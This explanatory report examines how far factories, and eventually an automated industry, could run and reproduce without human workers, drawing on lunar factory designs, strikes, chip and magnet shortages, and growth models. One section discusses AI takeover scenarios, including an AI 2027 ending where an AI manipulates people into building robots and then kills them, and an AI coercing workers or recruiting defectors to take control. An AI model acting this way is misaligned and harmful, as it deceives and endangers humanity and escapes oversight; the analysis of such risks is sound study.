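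The Cornell robots confirm that a machine can assemble a working copy of itself. But people had made every motor, magnet and chip, so the experiment reached only NASA's Phase A, which FANUC's robot factories have gone beyond. Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that factories where robots build robots belonged to science fiction, which is true only if the robots must also make all the parts.

RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in England, automated some of the part-making but none of the assembly, whereas the Cornell robots automated only the assembly. RepRap's 3D printer builds objects from layers of melted plastic, and in 2008 one printer made the plastic parts for another. The printers could make about half of their own parts, not counting fasteners. People bought the steel rods, motors and circuit boards and put the printers together.

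Bowyer intended people to do this work. He compared the arrangement to the one between flowers and insects, since people would help the printer reproduce and get useful objects from it. The printer spread quickly, and the project estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. That growth shows that people wanted a cheap printer, but it is not evidence of closure. A printer that could make 90% of its parts would still have needed a chip from a plant costing billions of dollars.

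Printing is also slow. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and other NASA engineers put the speed of commercial printers at 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At 0.1 kg an hour, a 300 kg printer would take over four months of non-stop work to print its own weight. They therefore expected a growing lunar industry to print moulds and cast most of its parts, much as in NASA's 1980 design.

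### Starting with partial closure

Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with a factory that could not copy itself. About 8 tonnes of equipment would land on the Moon first, including three humanoid robots that people on Earth would control. This equipment would make a cruder set of machines, 2.5 times as heavy because the first metals would be poor. Each generation would make a better one, with fewer hard-to-make parts from Earth. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth.

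In their model, landing 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years produces 156 tonnes of self-sufficient industry with 60 robots. Landing 41 tonnes allows faster growth, to 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots. If the lunar industry never makes its own chips, shipments grow exponentially, as in the arithmetic above.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- At the speed of current printers, one generation could take as long as ten years to build the next.
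- Robots three times slower at assembly raise the mass to be landed to about 83 tonnes, unless the schedule stretches by six to eight years.
- Reducing the time with solar power from 70% to 40% cuts growth by more than a factor of ten.

The largest assumption is about chips. The engineers set the rising share of locally made electronics as a target in their spreadsheet rather than calculating it. They expected robots eventually to build lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, on the Moon "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". But these machines are hard to build on Earth. The most advanced ones come from a single Dutch company, ASML, weigh well over 100 tonnes, and contain about 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. The lunar factories could use much simpler chips, but the model does not show what equipment would be needed to make them.

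*Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from a 2015 space conference, calls standardised parts essential for keeping the parts list short. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, would avoid chips by using vacuum tubes, the glass or ceramic devices that computers used before transistors. Vacuum tubes are bulky and use a lot of power, so a factory that relied on them could hardly run the large AI models that general-purpose robots now use.

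*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) gives a more cautious assessment, based on models of settlements with local production. With a pilot plant designed to make 100 tonnes of goods a year, a settlement still needs 419 tonnes of deliveries over ten years, down from 1,000, because the plant takes three years to reach full output and needs some imported inputs. Local manufacturing also raises the average electricity demand of a 1,000-person settlement from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

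Turyshev also includes wear, which the simple doubling schedules ignore. If *K* is the working equipment, *P* the new equipment added each year and *δ* the share that permanently wears out each year, *K* changes by *P* − *δK* a year. The stock therefore can't grow beyond *P*/*δ*. If 6% wears out each year, for example, adding 1,000 tonnes a year can't increase the stock beyond about 16,700 tonnes. In Turyshev's reference case, wear lengthens the building period from 9 years to about 13 when 3,000 tonnes arrive each year, and the settlement never reaches its target size when only 1,000 tonnes do.

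Turyshev counts each class of equipment separately, because extra structural metal can't make up for a missing sensor. He considers pilot plants that use local resources credible within 10 to 20 years, but thinks broad industrial renewal would take decades longer. He gives no date for full independence from Earth.

### Do these designs apply to Earth?

The lunar designs need compact factories because launches are expensive. On Earth, a robot factory can buy its chips from Taiwan and its bearings from Sweden or Japan, so no single site has to make everything. Metzger and colleagues point out that businesses and industries don't copy themselves as units. They grow as networks, adding a steel mill in one place and a motor plant in another, with no common copying cycle.

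Materials are also easier to obtain on Earth. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, while mines on Earth commonly dig ore with around 5,000. Water, carbon and oxygen are plentiful too, so a factory on Earth would not face the hydrogen shortage that nearly made the 1980 design unworkable.

The same arithmetic applies to factories on Earth, where people are the input that factories can't make. Suppose a network of factories that supply all of each other's equipment once needed 1,000 workers, and automation takes over 96% of the work. The network still needs 40 workers, who are its equivalent of vitamin parts. After ten doublings, it would need about 41,000. The number would stay at 40 only if the share of work left to people halved with each doubling, which is the same condition as for lunar imports.

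Partial automation is still very valuable, since those 40 people produce what 1,000 did before. The network can also add workers, so it would keep growing until they became scarce, whereas a lunar factory missing a single chip would have to stop and wait for a rocket.

Japan's trade ministry once set self-copying as a goal for factories on Earth. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), a study it supported from 1973 to 1976 described a plant that ten people would run instead of about 750, and that would eventually diagnose, expand and reproduce itself. The government then put 12 billion yen into a seven-year programme. Factories have since come close to such low staffing in some kinds of production, but none can reproduce itself.

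The team assumed the seed's size of 100 tonnes, so that figure does not show how small a self-sufficient industrial economy could be. Today's chip industry suggests that the minimum is very large. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese factories, and no single country has all of these.

That probably overstates the minimum for an industry that only had to reproduce itself. Much of the world economy makes things such an industry wouldn't need, such as clothes, films and breakfast cereal. Older chips would be enough for most machine tools and programmable logic controllers. Engineers could also standardise parts, as NASA's team did when it cut 84 elements to 18.

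The robots limit how far this simplification can go. Fixed programs can run on old chips, but the learned models that might replace human assemblers and repairers run on some of the most advanced chips. An automated industry would therefore have to include the chip industry, or train models small enough for simpler hardware. To find out how much else it would need, someone would have to compile a parts list for such an industry on Earth, which NASA's team did not have time to do for the Moon.

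## What stops when workers or parts are missing

No one has compiled such a parts list, but strikes, lockdowns and trade disputes have shown a few of the things that belong on it. Each deprived otherwise working factories of something they needed. The delay before output fell shows how long they could run without it, and the recovery shows how hard it was to replace.

### When workers stay away

On 5 June 1998, 3,400 workers walked out of a General Motors plant in Flint, Michigan, that stamped sheet-metal parts. Six days later, 5,800 more struck at a nearby plant that made spark plugs, filters and instruments. Within weeks GM had run out of parts at 27 of its 29 North American assembly plants and had sent home nearly 200,000 other people. The strikes lasted 54 days, and GM lost production of roughly half a million vehicles.

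Stamping is the most automated work in a car plant, but people still had to change the dies, clear jams and ship the panels, and few other plants had the right dies. Economists model this dependence as a fixed recipe. If each car needs an amount *a* of an input and the plant has an amount *x*, that input allows *x*/*a* cars. The scarcest input sets the total, so a plant missing just one part makes no cars. The 9,200 strikers could therefore stop the work of about twenty times as many people, and the size of the loss is a poor measure of how much human labour goes into a car.

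Highly automated process plants are better able to keep running without their usual workers. ExxonMobil locked about 650 workers out of its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, in May 2021, and managers and temporary staff ran it for ten months. At Samsung Electronics, about 6,500 workers joined a strike in July 2024, and the company reported no loss of chip output. The strikers were only about one in twenty Samsung employees, though, and neither company ran its plants without people.

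The lockdowns of 2020 kept many people at home. British factories built 197 cars that April, compared with about 71,000 a year earlier. The Federal Reserve first estimated that US output of vehicles and parts fell by more than 70% in April, manufacturing as a whole by about 14%, and electricity and gas supply by about 1%. Car plants also closed because showrooms had, so missing workers explain only part of the fall in car output.

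In Wuhan, the memory-chip maker YMTC kept its plant running through the strictest lockdown, while Foxconn's phone assembly plants elsewhere in China were still at half their usual seasonal capacity in early March. Chip workers already wore protective suits and stood far apart, and the authorities let them travel to work. Electricity also depended on a few people who were hard to replace. New York's grid operator had several dozen control-room staff live on site for weeks to keep them from catching the virus.

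### When one part is missing

Carmakers cancelled many of their chip orders in spring 2020 because they expected a long slump, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of laptops and phones. Car sales recovered within months, but a chip takes three or four months to make, and by December carmakers were cutting production. S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, estimated that the shortage cut production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, about a tenth of what the world would otherwise have built, and by another 3 million in 2022.

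Toyota kept up production longer than most carmakers during the chip shortage, having asked suppliers after Japan's 2011 earthquake to keep two to six months' stock of chips. But in September 2021 it cut its planned output by 40%, after Covid outbreaks closed parts and chip-packaging plants in South-East Asia.

Two shutdowns in 2021 showed how much human work it takes to restart a chip plant. A fire in March burned about 600 square metres of a clean room at Naka, Japan, where Renesas makes chips for cars. As many as 1,600 people a day worked on the repairs, some of them sent by carmakers and equipment makers. The plant restarted after four weeks and took about three months to regain its earlier output. In February, a winter storm cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, for a few days, and the plant took about six weeks to return to nearly normal operation.

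A shortage of small parts such as rare-earth magnets can also stop a large factory. Robots, electric cars and many ordinary car components use these magnets in their motors. China made 94% of the strongest type in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). On 4 April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Magnet exports fell by about 75%, according to *China’s rare earths are flowing again, but not freely* (Amann, Piovaccari, Chen and colleagues, 2025). CLEPA, the European suppliers' trade association, said in *Urgent action needed* that suppliers had received only about a quarter of the licences they had applied for, and that several production lines and plants had closed.

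Ford stopped its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, four to eight weeks after the rare earth controls began (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Jim Farley, called the rare earth supply "hand-to-mouth" in Bloomberg's *Ford CEO Says Rare Earth Supply Is ‘Day to Day’ After Plant Halt* (2025). But the company had only brought forward a week of planned downtime, according to Ford Authority's *Ford Explorer Production Temporarily Paused Over Rare Earth Magnet Shortage* (2025), so the stoppage may have reduced output very little. AutoTechInsight's *Suzuki halts production of Swift models* reports that Suzuki also suspended production of its Swift and expected to restart partially on 13 June.

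A plant's stock of magnets lasts longer if some deliveries continue. If the stock would last *S* days with no deliveries, and deliveries fall to a fraction *f* of what the plant uses, it lasts *S*/(1 − *f*) days. A 30-day stock therefore lasts 40 days if deliveries cover a quarter of use. China's rare earth magnet exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June 2025, about two thirds of the 2024 monthly average (Li, 2025, *EU share of China’s rare earth magnet shipments jumps in June*), and the recovery came in time for most carmakers.

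Replacing China's supply would take much longer. New mines take about eight years on average, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Magnet makers reacted faster by switching to holmium, which the April rules did not cover. In October China added holmium and equipment for processing rare earths to its list. A country could then lack both the magnets and the machines to make them, which is the problem of closure on a national scale. China paused the October rules after a month, and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that the pause now runs to 10 January.

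### Honda's missing two-cent chips

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, makes more than 100 billion diodes, transistors and other simple parts a year, at an average price of about two cents each. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, citing concerns about its chief executive (Dutch government, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October (Daily Sabah, *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

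Honda began to cut output at its American and Canadian plants on 27 October and stopped its Mexican plant the next day. Production began returning to normal in the second half of November, partly because Honda used other components, according to Reuters' *Honda Resumes Normal N. America Production* (2025). By Honda's count, its North American output fell from 134,454 cars in October to 53,646 in November, 61% below the previous November, then recovered to 117,601 in December and 139,348 in January.

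The loss depended on how long the stock lasted and how long it took to find a substitute. Honda's stock lasted 23 days, and the restart began 44 to 51 days after the exports stopped, so Honda was short of chips for three to four weeks. At the previous November's rate of about 4,600 cars a day, that is a loss of between 96,000 and 128,000 cars. Honda's finance chief put the loss at 110,000, according to WardsAuto. The estimate is close partly by luck, because it leaves out the plants that kept running at a lower rate and the gradual restart.

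Nation Thailand's *Honda lowers full-year profit forecast* (2025) puts the estimated cost of the Nexperia chip shortage to Honda at 150 billion yen, or about 9,000 dollars per lost car. EVMagz reports that Noriya Kaihara, a Honda vice president, blamed the company's reliance on a single supplier for some components. Volkswagen also needed Nexperia's chips but avoided shutdowns by buying from another supplier, according to Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*. Both companies' plants are full of robots, so automation does not explain why Honda had to stop production and Volkswagen did not.

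China eased its export ban in November 2025, but the chips have stayed scarce, and the dispute over control of Nexperia was still unresolved in September 2026, according to Yicai Global. Nexperia's interim chief executive says in CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain* that the company was "totally oversubscribed" in November 2026 because other chip companies were moving capacity to products for AI data centres.

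| Interruption | What was missing | Time until output fell | Output lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM strikes, 1998 | 9,200 workers at two parts plants | days to weeks | about half a million vehicles | after the 54-day strike |
| Lockdown of British car plants, 2020 | workers, and also buyers | days | over 99% of April's cars | gradual, from May |
| Car chip shortage, 2021 | many kinds of chip | about eight months after carmakers cancelled orders | over 9.5 million vehicles in the first year | about two years |
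| Magnet controls, 2025 | about 75% of China's exports | four to eight weeks | no reliable total | exports at two thirds of normal by June |
| Nexperia dispute, 2025 | packaged chips from China | just over three weeks | 110,000 Hondas in North America | about two months for Honda there |

### How plants prepare to run without people

Machining cells at FANUC can run unattended for a month, but some simpler installations can do so for much longer. The Norwegian oil company Equinor opened its Oseberg H platform in the North Sea in 2018 without living quarters or a helicopter deck. Staff on another platform control it, and technicians come by ship once or twice a year. It can run alone for so long because it only sends oil through its wells and valves to a platform where people process it.

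Power stations need a lot of maintenance, so their owners schedule it for planned shutdowns. An American nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 or 24 months and then stops for about a month, while around 1,000 extra workers refuel and repair it. If they work 12-hour days for 30 days, that is 360,000 hours, equal to about 120 full-time jobs over 18 months, on top of the hundreds of people who work there all year.

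Spare parts help only if a worker or machine can install them. Suppose a plant has 500 critical parts, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. Without spares, its chance of getting through the year would be about 1 in 24,000 (0.98⁵⁰⁰). With one spare for each part, the chance rises to about 90%, because the plant would stop only if the same part failed twice.

Stocks of materials are easier to arrange. In September 2024 a hurricane closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon for chips. The mines were shut for a couple of weeks or more, but chip production continued because companies further along the supply chain had stocks of quartz and crucibles. The IEA estimates that running a stockpile to cover a year of exposed rare-earth imports would cost countries outside China about $200 million, net.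 It estimates that a full cut-off would put products worth $6.5 trillion a year at risk, a figure that includes the whole price of a car that lacks a magnet.

### Could AI systems keep chips, power and factories going?

Most people stayed at work during all these interruptions. In Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, everyone disappears at once, and the result depends on what AI systems already run as well as on how capable they are. Cotra writes that if people had still been maintaining the power stations, even an AI capable of that work might not build robots quickly enough to save the grid. As at Honda, stocks would have to last until a substitute was found.

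Those stocks would run out at different times. A grid has to match supply and demand every second, and data centres usually keep only a few days' fuel for their backup generators. Spare parts might last months, and chips already in use could last years. An AI population would therefore need to replace power workers long before chip workers. Cotra adds that the AI population could at first grow without new chips by making its software more efficient.

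A similar threshold appears in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In that ending, an AI with its own goals uses the race between the United States and China to persuade people to deploy it ever more widely. They build robots for it, and it kills them only once it has enough robots to keep industrialising without them. The AI Futures Project says it aimed for predictive accuracy but depicted one of many possible futures. The scenario illustrates how people could help an AI stop depending on them, but it is not evidence that robots will be ready as soon as it depicts.

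In Cotra and Lee, Lee expects self-sufficiency to take decades and gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Even after someone builds a humanoid that matches a person, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots needed. Lee's example of slow scaling is sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well six years ago but are still not everywhere. Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough, because if every chip worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind.

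TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant by about a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The plant's yield was soon about the same as that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so technicians' knowledge can move quickly when someone is there to teach it. Nobody has tested what happens without a teacher. Cotra argues that training AI on what these workers know would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

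If Lee is right, dependence on people might restrain AI for a long time, since a hostile system would still need them. The main reply is that such a system could pay, persuade or order people to do the work. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before factories are fully automated. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but thinks it would need tens of millions of people and hopes they would not put up with it.

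The strikes give some support to both sides. In Flint, 9,200 people stopped most of a giant company, so workers at a bottleneck can have great power. But they had a union and knew whom they were striking against, while a quartz miner at Spruce Pine may not know which data centre the quartz serves. Strikes tend to end in a deal. In 2023, a six-week strike against Detroit's three largest carmakers ended when they agreed to raise pay by 25% over four and a half years. But at Beaumont, ExxonMobil kept its refinery running with replacement workers and did not need a deal to do so.

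Human labour would therefore restrain an AI only if enough people recognised the danger, refused to work together, and held out for longer than the AI's stocks lasted. Such a refusal becomes harder to sustain as the number of necessary workers falls. Cotra points out that if a few thousand or a few hundred workers were enough, an AI might need only that many coerced people or willing defectors. It might take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

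### Short shocks and redesigned industries

These interruptions make an industry without people look easier to sustain than it would be. Each removed only a few inputs, and the rest of the world helped with the repair. Renesas could call on 1,600 people a day, and Honda could buy other chips. If everyone disappeared, that help would disappear too.

However, these stoppages hit factories that people had designed around human workers and small stocks. Companies can change that design if they have years instead of weeks. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry cut the country's demand for rare earths by 30%, according to the IEA. BMW already builds electric cars whose motors use electromagnets and need no rare earths. Lee thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if engineers put bigger knobs on machines. A stoppage of a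 few weeks cannot show how many people a redesigned industry would still need.

Cotra would like someone to map every step that AI depends on, from mines to power stations, and count how many people are still needed to keep the AI systems running. Repeating the count every year would show whether the number was falling towards thousands. For now, Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess.

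## Estimates of how fast automated industry could reproduce itself

Cotra's yearly count would measure how many people the machines still need, but not how fast the machines could multiply once the count reached zero. No fully automated industry exists to observe, so researchers estimate that speed from how fast people build robots today and how much equipment it takes to make more equipment.

### How fast people can build robots

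*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
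| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot output doubles fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers use them to inspect and guard sites.

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, customers would want far more of them than factories could make. To see how production might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at industries that had faced a similar jump in demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after the jump.

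| Industry | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

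One estimate takes 1.4 to 2.2 as the usual wartime speed-up, excluding rubber and drones. Output of robotic arms now grows by about 9% a year. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a yearly growth factor of 1.5 to 2.4, so output would double every 10 to 20 months instead of every eight years. Wars are an imperfect comparison. Governments could speed up production by ordering car plants to make tanks, but demand for a robot that could replace a worker might be much larger than demand for tanks.

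Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory could take six to nine months to build in China but would take two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant might take only six to ten months. They estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet of factory space, about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

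The range for the number of people needed to run the plants is based on battery and car factories. The same floor area would need almost 800,000 people at the staffing level planned for Agility's factory in Oregon, which is 500 people for 70,000 square feet. Larger plants would probably need fewer people per square foot, but none of these figures includes the people who make the parts.

Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, are the parts most likely to run short. The typical humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids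 made in 2025. Robots with highly dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would hardly be a problem.

Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, but not the clean rooms of a chip plant, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times in a demand surge. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Extrapolating from wartime speed-ups alone would have given 10 to 30 million. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout, and leave out any gain from robots that build robots.

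### Forethought's three stages

That gain is the subject of Forethought's research note, which divides an "industrial explosion" into stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones while it advises each of them and coordinates whole projects. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold by bringing average workers up to the level of the best (a factor of two), making all firms run as well as the top ones (three), and moving office workers into manual jobs (two). The guess is generous. Top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so the first two factors overlap, and better advice to workers doesn't make machines such as stamping presses run faster.

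Robots then replace the manual workers too, and a network of factories can copy itself. One of Forethought's two estimates of the first doubling time starts from US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (The note mistakenly gives both figures in billions.) If all that value took the form of new equipment, matching the existing stock would take about two years. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation and better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

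The other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. Suppose it costs $100,000, works around the clock and is twice as productive as a typical manual worker, who earns $40,000 a year in the United States. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. New robots also need new factories, which lengthens the time to one or two years. Replacing paid engineers with AI might shorten this to about one year. This method is weaker, because money that robots earn by cleaning or harvesting only turns into more robots if the factories that make them can expand. Forethought also prefers the manufacturing figures and calls its note rough. It estimates the first doubling time as "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix.

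Robots should also become easier to make as output grows. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles, based on the history of other industries. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take 3 years, the next three 1.5 years and the next three 0.75 years. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 6 years, so growth can't keep speeding up this way indefinitely.

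Forethought bases its estimate of the limit on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests doubling times of days or weeks for its final stage, nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. This is weak evidence. Rats show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they only have to make more rats, and they eat food that other organisms have made.

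### The von Neumann growth rate for one good

Forethought's manufacturing estimate is a rough version of the calculation for the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

Imagine an economy that makes one good, which serves as both raw material and machinery. It produces *x* units a year, and these go to three uses:

- Production uses up *ax* units as inputs.
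- The economy needs *kx* units of machinery to make *x* units a year. A share *d* of the machinery wears out each year, so replacing it takes *dkx* units.
- To grow at rate *g*, the economy must add *gkx* units of machinery.

If nothing is left over, *x* = *ax* + *dkx* + *gkx*. Dividing by *x* and solving for *g* gives

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

Suppose that production uses up half its output (*a* = 0.5), that the machinery equals one year's output (*k* = 1) and that 8% of it wears out each year (*d* = 0.08). Then *g* is 0.42 a year, and the doubling time, ln 2 divided by *g*, is about 20 months.

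Forethought's figures give a growth rate of (1 − *a*)/*k* = 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year. At that rate the stock of machines would double in 17 months, rather than the two years Forethought estimates, because new machines start making more machines before the doubling is complete. Subtracting 8% a year for wear lengthens this to about 21 months, so the two effects Forethought omits largely cancel out.

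In this formula, the doubling time depends more on how many hours machines run and how long they take to build and install than on the extra machinery needed to replace workers. If machines ran twice as many hours, *k* would fall to 0.5 and the economy would double in 9 months. If the robots and computers that replaced the workers added a tenth to the machinery, the doubling time would rise only from 20 months to 22. If every machine took six months to build and install, the doubling time would be about 24 months, and with a two-year delay it would be about 36.

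In an economy with many goods, *a*, *k* and *d* become tables that list, for each industry, what it uses up, what equipment it holds and what wears out. The equation must then hold for every good at once. In general, only one mix of industries can keep growing at the fastest possible rate with nothing left over, and a computer can find that mix and its growth rate.

### Binder's calculation for 398 industries

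In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, filled in these tables with US data. The official input-output tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and Binder used the 398 that suited the calculation. Binder then added figures for each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out, along with two new industries that make robots and supply computing. Binder assumes that robots and AI can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

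Each row of this table adds one more cost to those above it. The figures are growth rates per year.

| | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed day and night | Every machine runs all week without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and wells need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
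| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would fall between the last two columns, because robots could maintain machines faster than human crews but some downtime is unavoidable. Before consumption, that range implies a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling time of 9 months to 1.2 years. If people consume a share of output set by a standard economic model of saving, the doubling time rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. The result depends heavily on that share. Binder's article in AI Frontiers gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half of its output.

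Robots and computers cost little in this calculation. Binder assumes a humanoid body costs $30,000, which would pay for itself in six weeks of non-stop work valued at $30 an hour. One server with eight AI chips would do the thinking for more than a hundred workers, based on a much-cited but very uncertain estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. At the fastest growth, robot makers account for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, while construction accounts for 19.5%, up from 4.7% today, and machinery for 17.1%, up from 1.1%.

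In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing cuts the growth rate under day-and-night staffing from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. The article nevertheless claims that such a rise would not significantly affect growth. Doubling in 18 months is still very fast, but humanoid robots now cost more than $30,000 and do much less than a human worker, so the higher cost assumptions deserve as much attention as the central ones.

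The assumption about mining and energy also looks optimistic. Falling ore grades mean that mines must dig more rock for the same metal, but this hardly slows growth because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, since building the industry for a fourfold larger economy would use most of the remaining oil. Binder also calculated growth for an economy that runs on electricity instead of fossil fuels, again assuming day-and-night staffing and no construction delays. The rate was 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, and 0.50 with nuclear power. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, which is supposed to account for leaving fossil fuels. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage would not give a steady supply from solar panels, and Binder agreed. If the economy gave up fossil fuels, two years would therefore be a better guess for the doubling time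 than one, and the AI Frontiers article gives roughly the same figure.

Construction delays are the other major factor that slows growth. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If buildings took two years and equipment three months, growth with day-and-night staffing would fall from 0.79 to 0.47, not counting any extra cost for mines or energy.

Binder ran a coarser version of the estimate for 18 industrial economies, and most had rates close to that of the United States. China was not included because reliable data were lacking.

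### Getting there from today's economy

These rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's US economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machine tools, metals and buildings.

A simple model shows how long the change might take. Suppose investors put a share *s* of today's output *Y* each year into a separate automated industry that reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. Its equipment, *K*, then grows by *gK* + *sY* a year. Total output has doubled once the automated industry makes as much as the old economy. If that takes equipment worth *v* years of output, it happens after

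*t* = ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)/*g* years

With *g* = 0.6, *v* = 3 and *s* = 0.13 (roughly the share of US output now invested in buildings and equipment), the first doubling takes about 4.5 years. If investors put in only a thousandth of output, it takes about 12.5 years. The share investors put in matters surprisingly little because the automated industry soon provides most of its own growth.

Binder then simulated the change across 71 broader industry groups. Machinery and metal production double within months, because so little of today's output goes to making more of them. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest, taking at least two years to double under any of the assumptions, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. If half of output goes to investment and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, utilities double in 4.3 years and again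 in another 2.3. If 30% of output goes to investment and new equipment takes a full year, their first doubling takes almost seven years.

Robots are not the bottleneck in this simulation. Their number passes 20 million in about the fourth year, a total that would take a few years to produce at the rates Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a surge in demand. But the simulation starts on the day robots can do everything. It also assumes a planner who directs investment to whichever industry needs it most, whereas real investors would make mistakes and duplicate each other's plants.

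Binder's later work suggests that the one-year figure could also be too slow. Current production methods suit an economy with expensive labour and cheap capital, and automation would reverse this. An automated economy could do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs. It could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because at these growth rates a machine's last 20 years are worth almost nothing. It might even return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Robots could supply the extra labour cheaply. Binder calculates that, with free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Together these changes give a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

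Those figures are much less certain than the 0.59 to 0.95, because nobody has built a modern industry that combines 1947 steel mills with 2017 robots. Binder calls this part of the series a grab bag of effects. The most certain of these effects, dropping what only human workers need, raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

### Full automation and scarce inputs

The calculation assumes full automation, which the evidence from real factories does not establish. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder largely agrees, writing that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, and that this may be right. The article in AI Frontiers argues that AI able to do every remote job could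 also operate a robot, since remote jobs already include demanding spatial and real-time work. Others dispute this view of dexterity, and the trials in car plants have not settled the question.

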